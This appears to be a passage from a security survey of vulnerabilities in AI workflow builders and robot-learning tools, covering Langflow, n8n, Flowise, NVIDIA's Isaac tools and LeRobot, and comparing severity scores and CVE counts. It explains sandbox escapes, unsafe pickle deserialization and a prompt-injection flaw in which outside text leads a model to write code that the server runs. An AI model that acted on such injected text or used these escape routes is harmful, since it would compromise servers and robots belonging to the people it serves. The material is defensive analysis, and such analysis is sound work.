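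On 28 October 2026 IBM published four more flaws in Langflow, two of them rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. According to IBM's description, quoted in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), one flaw lets an attacker run code without logging in by requesting the list of MCP tools. IBM described another as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". *Langflow* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, identifies these two flaws as the ones rated 9.8. IBM did not make clear whether servers with automatic login turned off were also vulnerable.

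Only version 1.13.0 fixes all four, not version 1.12.8, which came out on the same day. Earlier fixes had mostly patched single endpoints, but version 1.13.0 also changes the design by turning automatic login off by default. A comment beside that setting in the previous version's code warned that automatic login "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". As with Ray, the safer default creates work for existing users, who may need to give their account a password before upgrading. Anyone who gets locked out and reinstalls Langflow can lose their workflows permanently.

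Another flaw appeared on 3 December 2026, despite the new default. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) rates it 8.8. Langflow used the same set of names for users' files and workflows' files, so a logged-in attacker could make the two collide and then read or change data that was not theirs. The flaw affects version 1.13.0. Unlike the worst flaws of the previous two years, it requires an account to exploit.

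Langflow's security problems may have causes other than careless developers. The researcher who wrote on HackerNoon found the developers receptive once they responded, and the person handling the report admitted that the process was new to them. The tool is also hard to protect because it is designed to run code, and many endpoints lead to the part that runs it. Fixing one endpoint protects only that endpoint. The developers could remove more of the danger by making every request pass through a single login check, or by running users' code somewhere it can do little harm.

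### n8n and the file that nobody uploaded

CVE-2026-21858 is a vulnerability in n8n that an attacker can use to turn a small confusion into control of a server. It affected versions from 1.65.0 up to, but not including, 1.121.0. The security company Cyera found the vulnerability, named it Ni8mare, and published it in January 2026.

A request to a web server can carry a content type, a label that tells the server whether the request contains, for example, an uploaded file or structured data. When n8n received an upload, it saved the file in a temporary location and recorded that location itself, but it kept structured data as the sender had written it. The part of n8n that handled web forms then looked for a list of uploaded files without checking which kind of request the list came from. An attacker could label a request as structured data, write their own list, and name a file that was already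 on the server. n8n would then copy that file into the workflow as if the attacker had uploaded it.

An attacker who could read files on an n8n server could become an administrator. By default, n8n stores its user accounts in a database file and the secret key that signs login sessions in a settings file, both on the server's disk. With the contents of both files, the attacker could forge a session that n8n accepted as the administrator's. Administrators can build workflows that run commands on the server, so the attacker could then run commands there too.

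The attack works only if the server has a form that accepts files from people who have not logged in. The attacker also needs a way to see the contents of the copied file, because putting it into a workflow does not send it to anyone. A chatbot that answers questions about uploaded documents would provide this, but a form that just stores job applications might not. Keeping the accounts in a separate database server removes one of the two files the attacker needs.

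For this reason, people disagreed about how serious the flaw was. n8n's advisory gave it the maximum CVSS score of 10, and Cyera stressed that it could lead to a complete takeover. Horizon3's researchers agreed the flaw was real but thought few installations would meet the conditions. The CVSS rules explain much of the difference. If an attack needs a particular configuration, the person scoring it must assume the server has that configuration. The 10 is therefore a reasonable measure of the damage to a server with a vulnerable form, but Horizon3 was right that it did not show how many such servers there were.

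Scoring each flaw separately can also understate the danger. CVE-2026-21858 by itself lets a stranger read files. Another n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613, lets someone with an account run commands. Researchers soon published an attack that combined the two, using a forged session to get the account access that the second flaw requires. A company that had postponed fixing the second flaw because it trusted its own staff would have misjudged the risk.

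### Why language sandboxes keep failing

n8n lets users write small pieces of JavaScript, called expressions, in a workflow's settings, for example to put a customer's name in capitals. It runs these on the server and tries to give them access only to the workflow's data. In December 2025, n8n's makers disclosed CVE-2025-68613, a flaw that let an expression reach the surrounding server program and run commands with that program's privileges. They rated its severity 9.9 out of 10 and added more checks on what an expression may contain.

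Several researchers found ways to get past these checks and escape the sandbox. n8n published them as CVE-2026-25049 in February 2026, about two months after it added the checks. The security company Endor Labs traced one of the escapes to a mistaken assumption about types. The filter compared the name of each property that an expression requested with a list of forbidden names, which worked only if the name was text. n8n is written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare that a value is text, but TypeScript checks this only when developers build the program, not when a user's expression runs. An attacker could therefore supply a value that was not text, which the filter did not recognise and JavaScript then converted into the forbidden name.

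Users can also write workflow steps in Python, which older versions of n8n ran through Pyodide, a version of Python that runs inside a JavaScript program. CVE-2025-68668, rated 9.9, let any user who could edit workflows escape this sandbox and run commands on the server. n8n had already added an option to run Python in a separate process, and version 2.0 made it the default.

A blocklist, which forbids known dangerous words or functions, works poorly in languages like JavaScript and Python, though it is a natural first defence because it leaves honest users' code alone. A program can avoid writing a forbidden name by assembling it from two harmless halves or by getting the same function from another object. Ordinary objects in both languages also keep links to the things that created them, and a program may be able to follow these links from a harmless piece of text to a function that runs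 code. A blocklist fails if the defender misses even one such route, including any that later versions of the language add.

An approved list can fail if the programming language makes other functions available by default, although it should be safer because it forbids everything the developers have not considered. Langflow had a component for running short Python programs that allowed only an approved set of modules, by default just the mathematics module. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* (2026) reports that this restriction did not stop an attack. Langflow ran the code with `exec` without specifying which built-in functions were available, and in that case Python supplies all of them, including those for opening files and importing other modules. IBM rated this flaw, CVE-2026-10561, at 10, partly because automatic login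 let strangers exploit it.

A more reliable method is to assume that users' code may escape the language's restrictions, and to have the operating system isolate it by running it as a separate program with its own small set of files and permissions. In the same month that Cyera published Ni8mare, JFrog's researchers escaped from n8n's newer Python sandbox as well. The escape gave them control of n8n when it ran users' code on the same machine as the main program, but when the code ran in a separate container, they controlled only that container.

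Stronger isolation can make workflows less useful, because they exist to connect systems. The warehouse workflow, for example, cannot run without its stored credentials. If users' code can read them, an attacker who stays inside the container may still steal the credentials. Owners can reduce the damage by giving each workflow only the credentials it needs.

### Prompts that become code

All the attacks so far required the attacker to write code or a carefully arranged request. Flowise, a workflow builder similar to Langflow, has a newer kind of flaw, CVE-2026-70477, in which text given to a language model becomes code on the server.

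Workflow builders can be vulnerable when they let a model write programs that the server then runs. If someone asks a chatbot for the average of 10,000 sales figures, having the model write a short program to calculate it is usually better than having the model answer directly. But an attacker who can influence the text the model receives may be able to make it write a different program. This is a form of prompt injection. The endpoint can look harmless to a reviewer because it accepts only plain language.

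One of Langflow's October flaws, CVE-2026-110193, is similar. Langflow includes an assistant that builds workflow components on request, and a user with a low-level account could make it produce or submit a component that ran operating system commands. IBM rated the flaw 8.8. Langflow had tried to filter such code before it ran, but IBM (2026) had reported in August that components written by the assistant could get past the scanning.

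The October flaw might not be serious by Sunkavally's standard. Langflow lets users run Python on the server by design, so a user who tricks the assistant may gain nothing new. The flaw matters if an owner has tried to stop some users from writing their own components, since the assistant would write the components for them. It would matter far more if the text that tricks the assistant came from outside, such as from an email that the workflow summarises, because the sender would not need an account.

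Trend Micro argued that attacks on models are less reliable than attacks on libraries. Here that is true of the first step, getting the model to write the attacker's program, because the model might ignore the attacker's text or write a program that does not work. But the attacker can usually try again with different wording, and once the model writes a working program, the server will run it like any other. Better training could make these attacks succeed less often, but the dependable fix is to treat the model's code as untrusted and run it in a container with few permissions. This again requires the developers to build a sandbox that the code cannot escape.

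### How far to trust a vulnerability report

These reports are strong evidence that the flaws exist, because anyone with a copy of the affected version can repeat the attack. Engelberg and Ouzan did this when they showed that the public databases were wrong about version 1.8.2. Most of the people who found the flaws work for companies that sell security products, and Levin and Sunkavally both end their accounts by advertising one. That could affect which flaws they look for and how alarming they make them sound, but it doesn't affect whether an attack works.

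The details in the official records are less reliable. IBM's bulletins nearly always give 1.0.0 as the first affected version, even for flaws in the MCP endpoints, although Langflow 1.0.0 came out before MCP existed. A published test for one of the October flaws lists only versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected, while IBM includes everything up to 1.12.8. A cautiously wide range does little harm to someone deciding whether to upgrade, but a researcher who used it to calculate how long flaws survive in Langflow would get the wrong answer.

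Counting the records can also mislead. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-1998* (2026) describes CVE-2026-0768, in which Langflow's code checker runs code from unauthenticated users. The same description fits CVE-2025-3248, and the entry does not specify the affected versions, so readers cannot tell from it whether this is a new flaw or the old one under another number. CVE-2026-9198 involves the same endpoint. The three records could represent three mistakes or one mistake that the developers never fully corrected. On 29 October, IBM published records for 29 other Langflow flaws. That one-day jump probably reflects when IBM finished preparing the records more than any change in the software.

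A vulnerability report does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, and evidence of attacks may come long after publication. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768 nearly eight months after its record appeared. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) warned in May of attacks on a different flaw that had been public since December. An owner who decided in March that neither flaw was being exploited might have been right at the time.

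The reports also do not show how common such flaws are in workflow builders generally, because researchers have concentrated on popular ones such as Langflow and n8n.

The reports give the least detail about what an intruder would do to an AI system. The researcher on HackerNoon pointed out that an attacker could read every key on a Langflow server and alter the saved workflows. In the warehouse, that could mean changing the instructions the language model receives. An attacker who controlled the server could do this, but the researchers stopped once they had shown that they could run a command.

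## Vulnerability reports on robotics simulators and robot-learning tools

Robotics simulators and robot-learning tools handle the model more directly than workflow builders, where a flaw mainly endangers the credentials stored around the model. These robotics tools train the policy, load it and pass its movements to the robot. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, Isaac Launchable and Isaac GR00T and Hugging Face's LeRobot received ten CVEs in total between August 2025 and May 2026. The reports are good evidence that an intruder could have taken over computers running this software, but they contain much less about what the intruder could then do to a policy or a robot. They cover tools from only two makers, so they cannot show whether other simulators, such as Gazebo or MuJoCo, are safer.

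### Files that a simulator loads

Before the robot arm's training begins, the simulator reads several kinds of file, and developers often get these files from someone else.

The scene describes the shape, weight, position and slipperiness of the objects around the robot. NVIDIA's simulators use a format called USD, in which one file can include others and an author can attach a Python script to an object. A downloaded warehouse scene may therefore contain a program.

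The robot description lists the arm's joints, how far each one turns, and which files hold the shapes of its parts. It is usually plain text that contains no code, so most of the risk comes from flaws in the program that reads it, such as path traversal. Some developers generate descriptions from templates that contain small calculations, and a poorly written template reader might run any code in the template.

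Most training settings are numbers, such as the policy's learning rate, but a few name a piece of code, such as a type of neural network layer. The simulator can look up the name in an approved list or pass the text to Python's `eval` function. Using `eval` takes less work to write, but it runs any Python expression, including one that executes a system command.

Checkpoints can run code if they use pickle, and training and test scripts load them constantly.

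An attacker could also use these files to do harm without any code, for instance by changing the friction in a scene so that the policy trains on incorrect physics. Researchers study this kind of tampering in laboratory experiments, while vulnerability reports deal with code. The reports on Isaac Lab concern training settings and deserialization.

### Isaac Lab

NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23356, a flaw in Isaac Lab, on 14 October 2025. The flaw was in the code that reads settings for Stable-Baselines3, an optional library of training algorithms. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23356* (2025) gives it a severity of 8.4 and lists version 2.2.1 as the fix. According to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025), the security company Snyk classed the flaw as "Eval Injection". This suggests that Isaac Lab ran some settings as code.

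Other labels for the same flaw are less helpful. Exploit Intel files it under missing authentication, although the flaw involves a settings file, which has no login. The entry's title describes the flaw as remote code execution, but its severity rating is for a local attack, which requires the attacker to already have some access to the machine. According to a note on the page, a language model generated the title.

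On a workstation with one user, the flaw probably adds little risk, since anyone who can edit the settings can usually edit the training script too. It matters more when people share training recipes, because many developers who would read a stranger's program before running it would open a stranger's settings file without checking it first.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-33210, followed on 16 December 2025. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-33210* (2025), NVIDIA says only that Isaac Lab contains a deserialization vulnerability that might lead to code execution. The severity rating also describes an attacker who works over a network, has a low-privilege account, and needs another person to do something. This would fit an intruder who puts a doctored checkpoint in a shared folder and waits for another user to load it, although NVIDIA does not specify which file or message is involved. Following Isaac Lab's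 instructions for shared clusters, described earlier, creates such a folder.

NVIDIA rated the flaw critical, at 9.0, partly because it judged that the damage could spread beyond Isaac Lab to other software. Without that judgement, the score would be 8.0, which counts as high. Isaac Lab 2.3.0 fixes the flaw.

Several reports misprinted the number as CVE-2025-32210. heise's *Security gaps* was one of them, and it also named the repaired product as Isaac Sim 2.3.0, although Isaac Sim is a different program with its own version numbers. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in NVIDIA Isaac Lab enables remote code execution* suggested that the number was a typo, because it already belonged to a flaw in a WordPress plugin. An administrator who searched for the number would have found the plugin and might have concluded that the warning did not apply to a robotics lab.

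### Isaac Launchable

Isaac Launchable lets people use NVIDIA's simulators through a web browser, without installing them or owning a powerful computer. One browser tab shows the simulator, and another runs Visual Studio Code, a program for writing and running code. Anyone who gets into the second tab can therefore run programs on the machine behind it, so security depends almost entirely on restricting access, as it does with Ray and Langflow.

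In December 2025 NVIDIA disclosed three flaws in Isaac Launchable, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA patches critical vulnerabilities in Isaac Launchable Platform* describes the first, CVE-2025-33222, as a hard-coded credential that let an attacker bypass the login. The other two, CVE-2025-33223 and CVE-2025-33224, involved programs that ran with more privileges than they needed. Excessive privileges alone do not give an outsider access, so the 9.8 rating for these two makes most sense if an outsider could already reach the programs, perhaps by using the hard-coded credential.

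NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) credits the discovery to Daniel Teixeira of the company's AI Red Team, which attacks NVIDIA's products to find weaknesses. The bulletin lists version 1.1 as the fix, while BeyondMachines tells users to install 1.11.1. NVIDIA's number is probably right, because a later flaw affects versions below 1.2.

NVIDIA disclosed that later flaw, CVE-2026-24212, in May 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24212* states that Launchable sent sensitive information over the network unencrypted, which could lead to code execution. The record does not specify the information, but a password or session token would explain how an attacker who read the traffic could then run code.

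Databases disagree about the severity of CVE-2026-24212. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24212* (2026), from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, gives it 7.5, assuming that the attacker is on a neighbouring network and that the attack is difficult. Secualive's *CVE-2026-24212* (2026), from a Japanese database, gives it 9.8, assuming that anyone on the internet could easily carry out the attack. The lower score seems more realistic because an attacker generally has to be somewhere along the path of unencrypted traffic to read it, for example on the same office Wi-Fi.

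### Two fixes and two bypasses in Isaac GR00T

Isaac GR00T is NVIDIA's general-purpose robot model, together with the software for training and running it. The model takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. It needs a powerful graphics processor, so users often run it on a server that exchanges messages with the robot. GR00T used a component called TorchSerializer to pack and unpack those messages.

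The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme, reports flaws to software makers and publishes them once a fix is ready. It told NVIDIA about two flaws in GR00T on 22 May 2025. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) reports that TorchSerializer did not check the data it unpacked, so a stranger could send a message that ran code as root, the account with full control of the machine. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T secure_server Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the `secure_server` method did not check who callers were before letting them use some functions.

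NVIDIA patched both flaws, and the advisories came out on 20 August, 90 days after the reports. The next day the same programme reported ways around both patches. Its researchers may have seen the new code before the advisories appeared, so the bypasses may have taken more than a day to find. Trend Micro says its staff studied the patches, spotted possible weaknesses and then had the company's AI system examine the updated code.

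NVIDIA patched the bypasses in November, again after about three months, and published their CVE entries on the 18th. The Zero Day Initiative released its advisory on the TorchSerializer bypass on 4 December and its advisory on the `secure_server` bypass on 9 December, so users had at least two weeks to install the new patches before either advisory appeared. Users who installed the August patches had believed for three months that they were safe. Trend Micro does not explain what those patches had missed.

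According to *CVE-2025-33183* (2025), a copy of NVIDIA's record for the TorchSerializer bypass, the flaw affects every version of GR00T N1.5 that lacks a particular code change. The record gives no safe version number, so users have to check the code's history for that change. The two original flaws share one number, CVE-2025-23296, while each bypass has its own, so the four reports became three CVEs.

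### One flaw, two severity scores

The Zero Day Initiative rates the TorchSerializer bypass 9.8 and describes a remote attack that needs no login. NVIDIA rates the same flaw 7.8, as reproduced in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-33183*. Both rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, the maximum, which contributes 5.9 points to each score, so the scores differ only because the two organizations disagree about how easy the attack is.

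The Zero Day Initiative assumes that the attacker can send messages to the GR00T server over a network, and its rating includes the full 3.9 points for ease of attack. NVIDIA assumes that the attacker can already act on the machine, which alone would reduce the total from 9.8 to 8.4. It also assumes that the attacker has an ordinary user account there. Together, these assumptions reduce the total to 7.8 and the points for ease of attack to 1.8.

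Each score suits a different installation. A score of 7.8 is fair if a researcher runs GR00T and a simulated robot on one computer and blocks outside connections, because only someone with access to that computer can send the server a message. But the model's size encourages running it on a separate server, where any other machine on the network may be able to reach it. The higher score fits the CVSS rules better, since scorers must assume a vulnerable configuration and connecting to a robot over a network is a normal use of this server.

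The choice of score matters because many organisations patch critical flaws (rated 9.0 or higher) within days and leave the rest for a regular update. A team that relied on NVIDIA's score could have left a GR00T server unpatched for weeks while following its own rules.

Later databases do not settle the disagreement. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T* (2025) also describes the TorchSerializer flaw as exploitable by a local user, but it may have followed NVIDIA's entry.

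The robotics cases offer only weak support for the suspicion that software makers want low scores for their own products and security companies want high scores for their discoveries. NVIDIA gave its own Isaac Lab flaw 9.0 and its Launchable flaws 9.8. For the login bypass in GR00T, the outside researchers were more lenient. Trend Micro reports a score of 7.3 for the original flaw, while *CVE-2025-33184* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 7.8 for the bypass.

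INCIBE's entry also classes the login bypass as code injection, in the same words NVIDIA used for the TorchSerializer flaw. A reader of the CVE entries alone would not learn that one flaw involved a login or that the other involved deserialization.

### LeRobot's policy server

LeRobot has a flaw much like the one in TorchSerializer. The program on the robot sends the choice of policy and then the robot's observations to LeRobot's inference server, called a policy server, which sends movements back. LeRobot used pickle for all three kinds of message, over a connection with no login or encryption.

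VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* rates the flaw, CVE-2026-25874, at 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) lists a score of 9.8 under CVSS 3, two points more than NVIDIA gave the TorchSerializer bypass. The two flaws are so similar that the gap probably comes more from the scorers' assumptions than from a difference in danger.

An attacker who can reach the policy server can send it a message that runs code there. The program on the robot also unpickles the movements it receives, so whoever controls the server can take over the robot's computer too. The messages are not encrypted or authenticated, so an attacker on the network between the two could also replace a genuine message with a malicious one.

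Valentin Lobstein, a researcher at VulnCheck, confirmed the attack on LeRobot 0.4.3. Another researcher, known as "chenpinji", had reported the same flaw in December 2025, according to The Hacker News. LeRobot's developers replied in January that the code was experimental and needed to be almost completely rewritten. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said LeRobot had so far been "primarily a research and prototyping tool", so the security of deployed robots had not been a strong focus.

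Lobstein found this hard to excuse because Hugging Face had created safetensors, which stores weights in files that cannot run code, to avoid the dangers of pickle. LeRobot saves its policies in that format, but the policy server used pickle for messages from the network. Lobstein also pointed out comments in the code that told an automatic checker to ignore the pickle calls. If these comments were added in response to the checker's warnings, at least one programmer had seen the danger and decided to accept it, much as Ray's developers accepted the missing login.

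Palma's explanation is reasonable for a student with a small robot arm on a desk. The examples in Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Inference* use an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. But the guide also offers to show readers how to connect over a network, which removes that protection, and it does not warn them about the consequences. Trossen Robotics recommends the same policy server to buyers of its arms. By July 2026 Hugging Face was promoting a dedicated command for deploying policies on real robots, so LeRobot was no longer just for prototypes.

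Replacing pickle would stop the messages from running code, but a stranger could still choose the robot's policy if the policy server still has no login. The server starts empty and loads whichever policy the first client requests, so a robot could end up with the wrong one without anyone exploiting a bug or tampering with a checkpoint.

### Did LeRobot 0.6.0 include the fix?

According to VulnCheck's advisory, the developers planned to fix the flaw in version 0.6.0. That version came out in July 2026, but public information does not show whether it contains the fix. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) announces new policies, benchmarks and "hundreds of bug fixes" but does not mention this fix.

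The vulnerability databases do not show whether 0.6.0 is safe. OSV's entry on the flaw (2026), updated on 16 July, nine days after the announcement, still listed 0.5.1 as the last affected version and gave no fixed version. Endor Labs' entry lists no patch either. OSV's affected range dates from before 0.6.0 existed, and possibly nobody has tested the new version since. Even an explicit statement that a version is fixed can be wrong, as happened with Langflow 1.8.2.

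A cautious user can check the code for pickle calls, or run the policy server on the same machine as the robot's program. LeRobot 0.6.0 replaced GR00T N1.5 with a newer model, and Hugging Face tells people who still need N1.5 to stay on LeRobot 0.5.1. Anyone who runs the policy server on 0.5.1 still has the flaw, even if the next version fixed it.

### Harm to the workstation, the policy and the robot

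The evidence is strongest for the computer that runs the tool. Lobstein's test showed that a message could run code on a LeRobot server, and Trend Micro prepares working demonstrations of the flaws it reports to makers. An intruder on such a machine could steal access tokens and model files, use the graphics processor, or move on to other computers. Owners of Ray clusters have suffered the same losses.

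Harm to the policy is a likely further step, but these reports do not demonstrate it. The security company Resecurity lists corrupted models among the possible consequences of the LeRobot flaw, and The Hacker News reproduces that list. An intruder with root access could overwrite a checkpoint, but would need to understand the policy to change it subtly.

The intruder could also leave the policy alone and change the movement commands on their way to the robot. The checkpoint would still match its provenance record, so checking the weights is not enough for a robot that depends on a policy server. The owner also needs to know that the commands came from those weights and reached the robot unchanged.

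If an intruder crashes a LeRobot policy server, the robot arm finishes its current batch of movements and stops. By default, a batch has 50 movements, which last less than two seconds at 30 a second. Stopping is a nuisance for an arm on a table, but it might make a walking robot fall over. False movement commands are more dangerous. The program on the robot can limit how far each command moves the arm, but an intruder who used the pickle flaw to take over that program could remove the limit. Industrial arms usually have a separate safety controller that restricts speed and force, and it should still work if the intruder cannot reprogram it. Even within the controller's limits, the arm could drop a load or put it in the wrong place.

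The LeRobot severity score of 9.3 does not include any of this. In MITRE's record of the flaw (2026), VulnCheck counted damage to the computers running LeRobot but none to other systems connected to them. Version 4.0 of CVSS has an optional field for danger to people, which VulnCheck left undefined, but that field does not affect the score.

The closest demonstrations on real machines involve flaws in the robots' own software. In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain root access to the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Laskov's *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (2026) explains that one works through a network cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi, while the other starts over Bluetooth and also uses Unitree's cloud service. Both require the attacker to be nearby. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026),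 the Bluetooth attack needs no password or pairing and worked on the G1's educational model with firmware up to version 1.5.2. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) adds that nobody had verified which firmware versions contain a fix.

LeRobot supports the G1, so a team could train a policy carefully and protect every checkpoint, then run the policy on a robot that a passer-by could take over. To injure someone deliberately, an attacker with root access to the robot's computer would still have to learn how to command the motors and get past any limits built into them.

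Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes flaws that would let strangers control other people's robot vacuum cleaners or hijack a type of four-legged robot that the US Air Force has tested. It reports that attackers can exploit most of the flaws in a new database of robot flaws without touching the machine. These findings make remote attacks on robots more plausible, but they are still discoveries by researchers, and they do not involve the tools that train policies.

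The public records for the flaws in Isaac Lab, GR00T and LeRobot do not mention any attack on a real victim. In the short assessments it adds to many CVE records, CISA entered "none" under exploitation for both Isaac Lab flaws and the TorchSerializer bypass, meaning that it knew of no attacks or published attack code. For LeRobot, it noted that attack code existed and that attackers could automate its use. Exploit Intel's entry for the TorchSerializer bypass lists an EPSS score of about 0.02%, which is a statistical model's estimate of the likelihood that attackers will use the flaw within 30 days.

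These assessments are weak evidence that no attacks have happened. CISA assessed CVE-2025-33210 sixteen minutes after NVIDIA published the record, according to the times in MITRE's copy, and assessed the LeRobot vulnerability within a day, so neither assessment covers the months that followed. Many robotics laboratories have nobody watching for intruders, and when an arm misses its target, the people working on it are likely to blame the policy before they suspect an attack.

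## Studies that count flaws across many tools

Langflow, Ray and LeRobot have long lists of known flaws partly because researchers chose to examine them. For a wider view, other research groups have counted developers' complaints, published vulnerabilities or attacks across many tools. They generally find that most flaws in AI tools are of kinds that existed long before AI. But their totals differ widely, and none of the groups has shown that AI tools are worse than comparable software.

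### What developers of AI projects report

Nguyen and colleagues started with the 687,653 models on the Hugging Face Hub that had at least one download and one like. They followed links from the models' pages to the GitHub projects behind them and removed posts by 36 automated accounts, which left about 2.2 million discussions. Only about 1% contained an obvious keyword such as "vulnerability" or "CVE", so they labelled 723 posts by hand and used them to train a small language model, distilBERT, to recognise security problems that developers had described in other words. The model flagged 14% of all the posts.

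They then read a random sample of the flagged posts and found that 116, about 13%, were not about security. One of these mentioned malware only because the model it discussed was meant to analyse malware. The researchers sorted the other 753 posts by the problems and solutions in them, and a single post could contain several of each.

| Theme | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and software | 945 | 369 |
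| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The most common problem, in 35% of posts, was incompatibility, where a program failed because a file, framework or library did not work with the rest. Unsafe or outdated packages from other developers appeared in 24%, code execution flaws in 23%, and insecure deployment, such as a server left open to the internet, in 22%. Unsafe deserialization alone came up 85 times.

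Incompatibility comes first because Nguyen and colleagues defined security broadly enough to include accidents as well as attacks. A model that crashed on an unfamiliar file type counted as a security problem because it was unavailable. Most security staff would call that an ordinary bug unless an attacker could cause it. Incompatibility can still lead to real vulnerabilities when it keeps people on old software. For example, users who need the older GR00T model have to stay on a version of LeRobot with a known flaw.

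The posts contained about one solution for every five problems with models and one for every 13 problems with data. The researchers also counted suggestions that may never have been carried out, so these ratios don't measure how often problems were fixed. A solution could also belong to a different theme from the problem it was meant to solve. For example, developers of the machine-learning library TensorFlow discussed an attack that used altered images to deceive a model, and the proposed solution was an ordinary software check on the input.

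Fewer than 4% of posts involved data integrity problems. This is only weak evidence that tampering is rare, since developers can't report changes they haven't noticed. The percentages also overweight Hugging Face, which supplied nearly half of the 753 posts but less than 3% of everything the classifier flagged.

### Old weaknesses in tools for language models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, collected 4,157 vulnerability reports from public databases, security companies and huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates and irrelevant entries, they had 529 flaws in 77 projects and classed 431 of them (81.5%) as traditional. Path traversal made up 23% of the total, injection 17% and poor access control 14%.

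They classified the other 98 as specific to language-model systems, but many of these are also long-known types of weakness in a new setting. Twenty-eight are unsafe deserialization during model loading, and 13 are poor access control in tools for managing models. Only 24 flaws, or 4.5% of the total, depended on an attacker manipulating a model's output, as in the Flowise flaw that turned a prompt into code.

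User-facing applications had 210 of the flaws, logging and management tools had 124, and training frameworks had 67. Programs that serve finished models had only 21, although the study covered as many of these programs as training frameworks. This may reflect where people searched. Most of the 567 projects that Wang and colleagues initially selected contributed no flaws. Since 348 of the 529 flaws came from huntr, some projects may have no recorded flaws only because no bounty hunter examined them.

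*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects. It found 890 known flaws, 71% of them in TensorFlow, Django and Ansible. Of these three, only TensorFlow is an AI tool; Django is for building websites and Ansible is for configuring servers. Of the 33 projects that specified package versions, 25 allowed at least one vulnerable version. An attacker could not necessarily exploit all 25 because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a project may never use the faulty part of a package.

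MCP is the standard through which AI applications use outside tools. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies poor input checking as the main cause of MCP flaws. It argues that the same flaws recur in unrelated projects because the standard leaves security decisions to each developer. If so, a stricter standard would prevent more flaws than fixing servers one at a time.

### Counts for robots and self-driving cars

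*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that the Robot Vulnerability Database contains more than 1,000 entries. It also describes 2022 research that found three design flaws in the security system of ROS 2, a common framework that lets the parts of a robot exchange messages. These flaws could let someone keep access after losing the right to it. The survey mentions a severity score that adds a robot's physical effects to the usual CVSS factors. Such a score could have reflected the danger to people that LeRobot's rating left out.

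*Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used the same scanner, Semgrep, on three self-driving projects. Apollo had the most findings, while Autoware Core had seven in its own code and none in its third-party libraries. Using one scanner searches the projects more evenly than counting published reports does. However, a scanner's findings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and Autoware Core may have had fewer because it contains less code.

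Both studies mainly concern software that runs on a robot or vehicle, so they provide little information about the simulators and training libraries used to produce a policy.

### Trend Micro's two totals

Trend Micro counted 2,986 AI-related CVEs, using language models to verify that each one was related to AI. Its yearly figures rise from about 50 in 2018 to 275 in 2022, 300 in 2023, over 450 in 2024 and over 1,000 in 2025. The company describes the rise from 2024 to 2025 as a 70% increase, but going from 450 to 1,000 is an increase of about 122%. A 70% increase would require a 2024 figure of nearly 600.

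A second report from the same company, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, gives a total more than twice as high. They searched a database of 330,239 CVEs and found 6,086 AI-related ones from 2018 to 2025. They first used keywords to find candidates. A language model then judged whether each one concerned AI, gave a confidence score, and sorted them into eight overlapping categories. By this count, AI-related CVEs rose only 34.6%, from 1,583 in 2024 to 2,130 in 2025.

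The two counts probably differ partly because they define AI software differently. In the second count, 3,127 flaws involve graphics processors and other hardware, including NVIDIA's drivers, which many people use for purposes other than AI. Without them the total falls to 2,959, very close to the first count. The yearly figures match less well. Without hardware, the second report's numbers work out to about 835 flaws for 2024, far more than the first report's 450.

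Mistakes by the language models could also affect the counts, but neither report gives an error rate. Nguyen and colleagues checked their own classifier and found that it had wrongly included 13% of the posts it flagged. If the second Trend Micro count had the same error rate, about 800 of its entries would be wrong.

In the second count, only 664 of the 6,086 entries specify the kind of flaw, and nearly half have no severity score. Girnus and colleagues still interpret the recent growth in flaws in language-model tools as a sign that attackers are following AI into everyday use, but that conclusion needs evidence of actual attacks.

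### How many exploited flaws are in AI products?

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. Of these, 28 (about 6%) were in AI products. A third were in content management systems such as WordPress, which run many websites. The AI products included Langflow, n8n, Flowise, Ray and the model-tracking tool MLflow, but no robotics simulators or robot-learning libraries.

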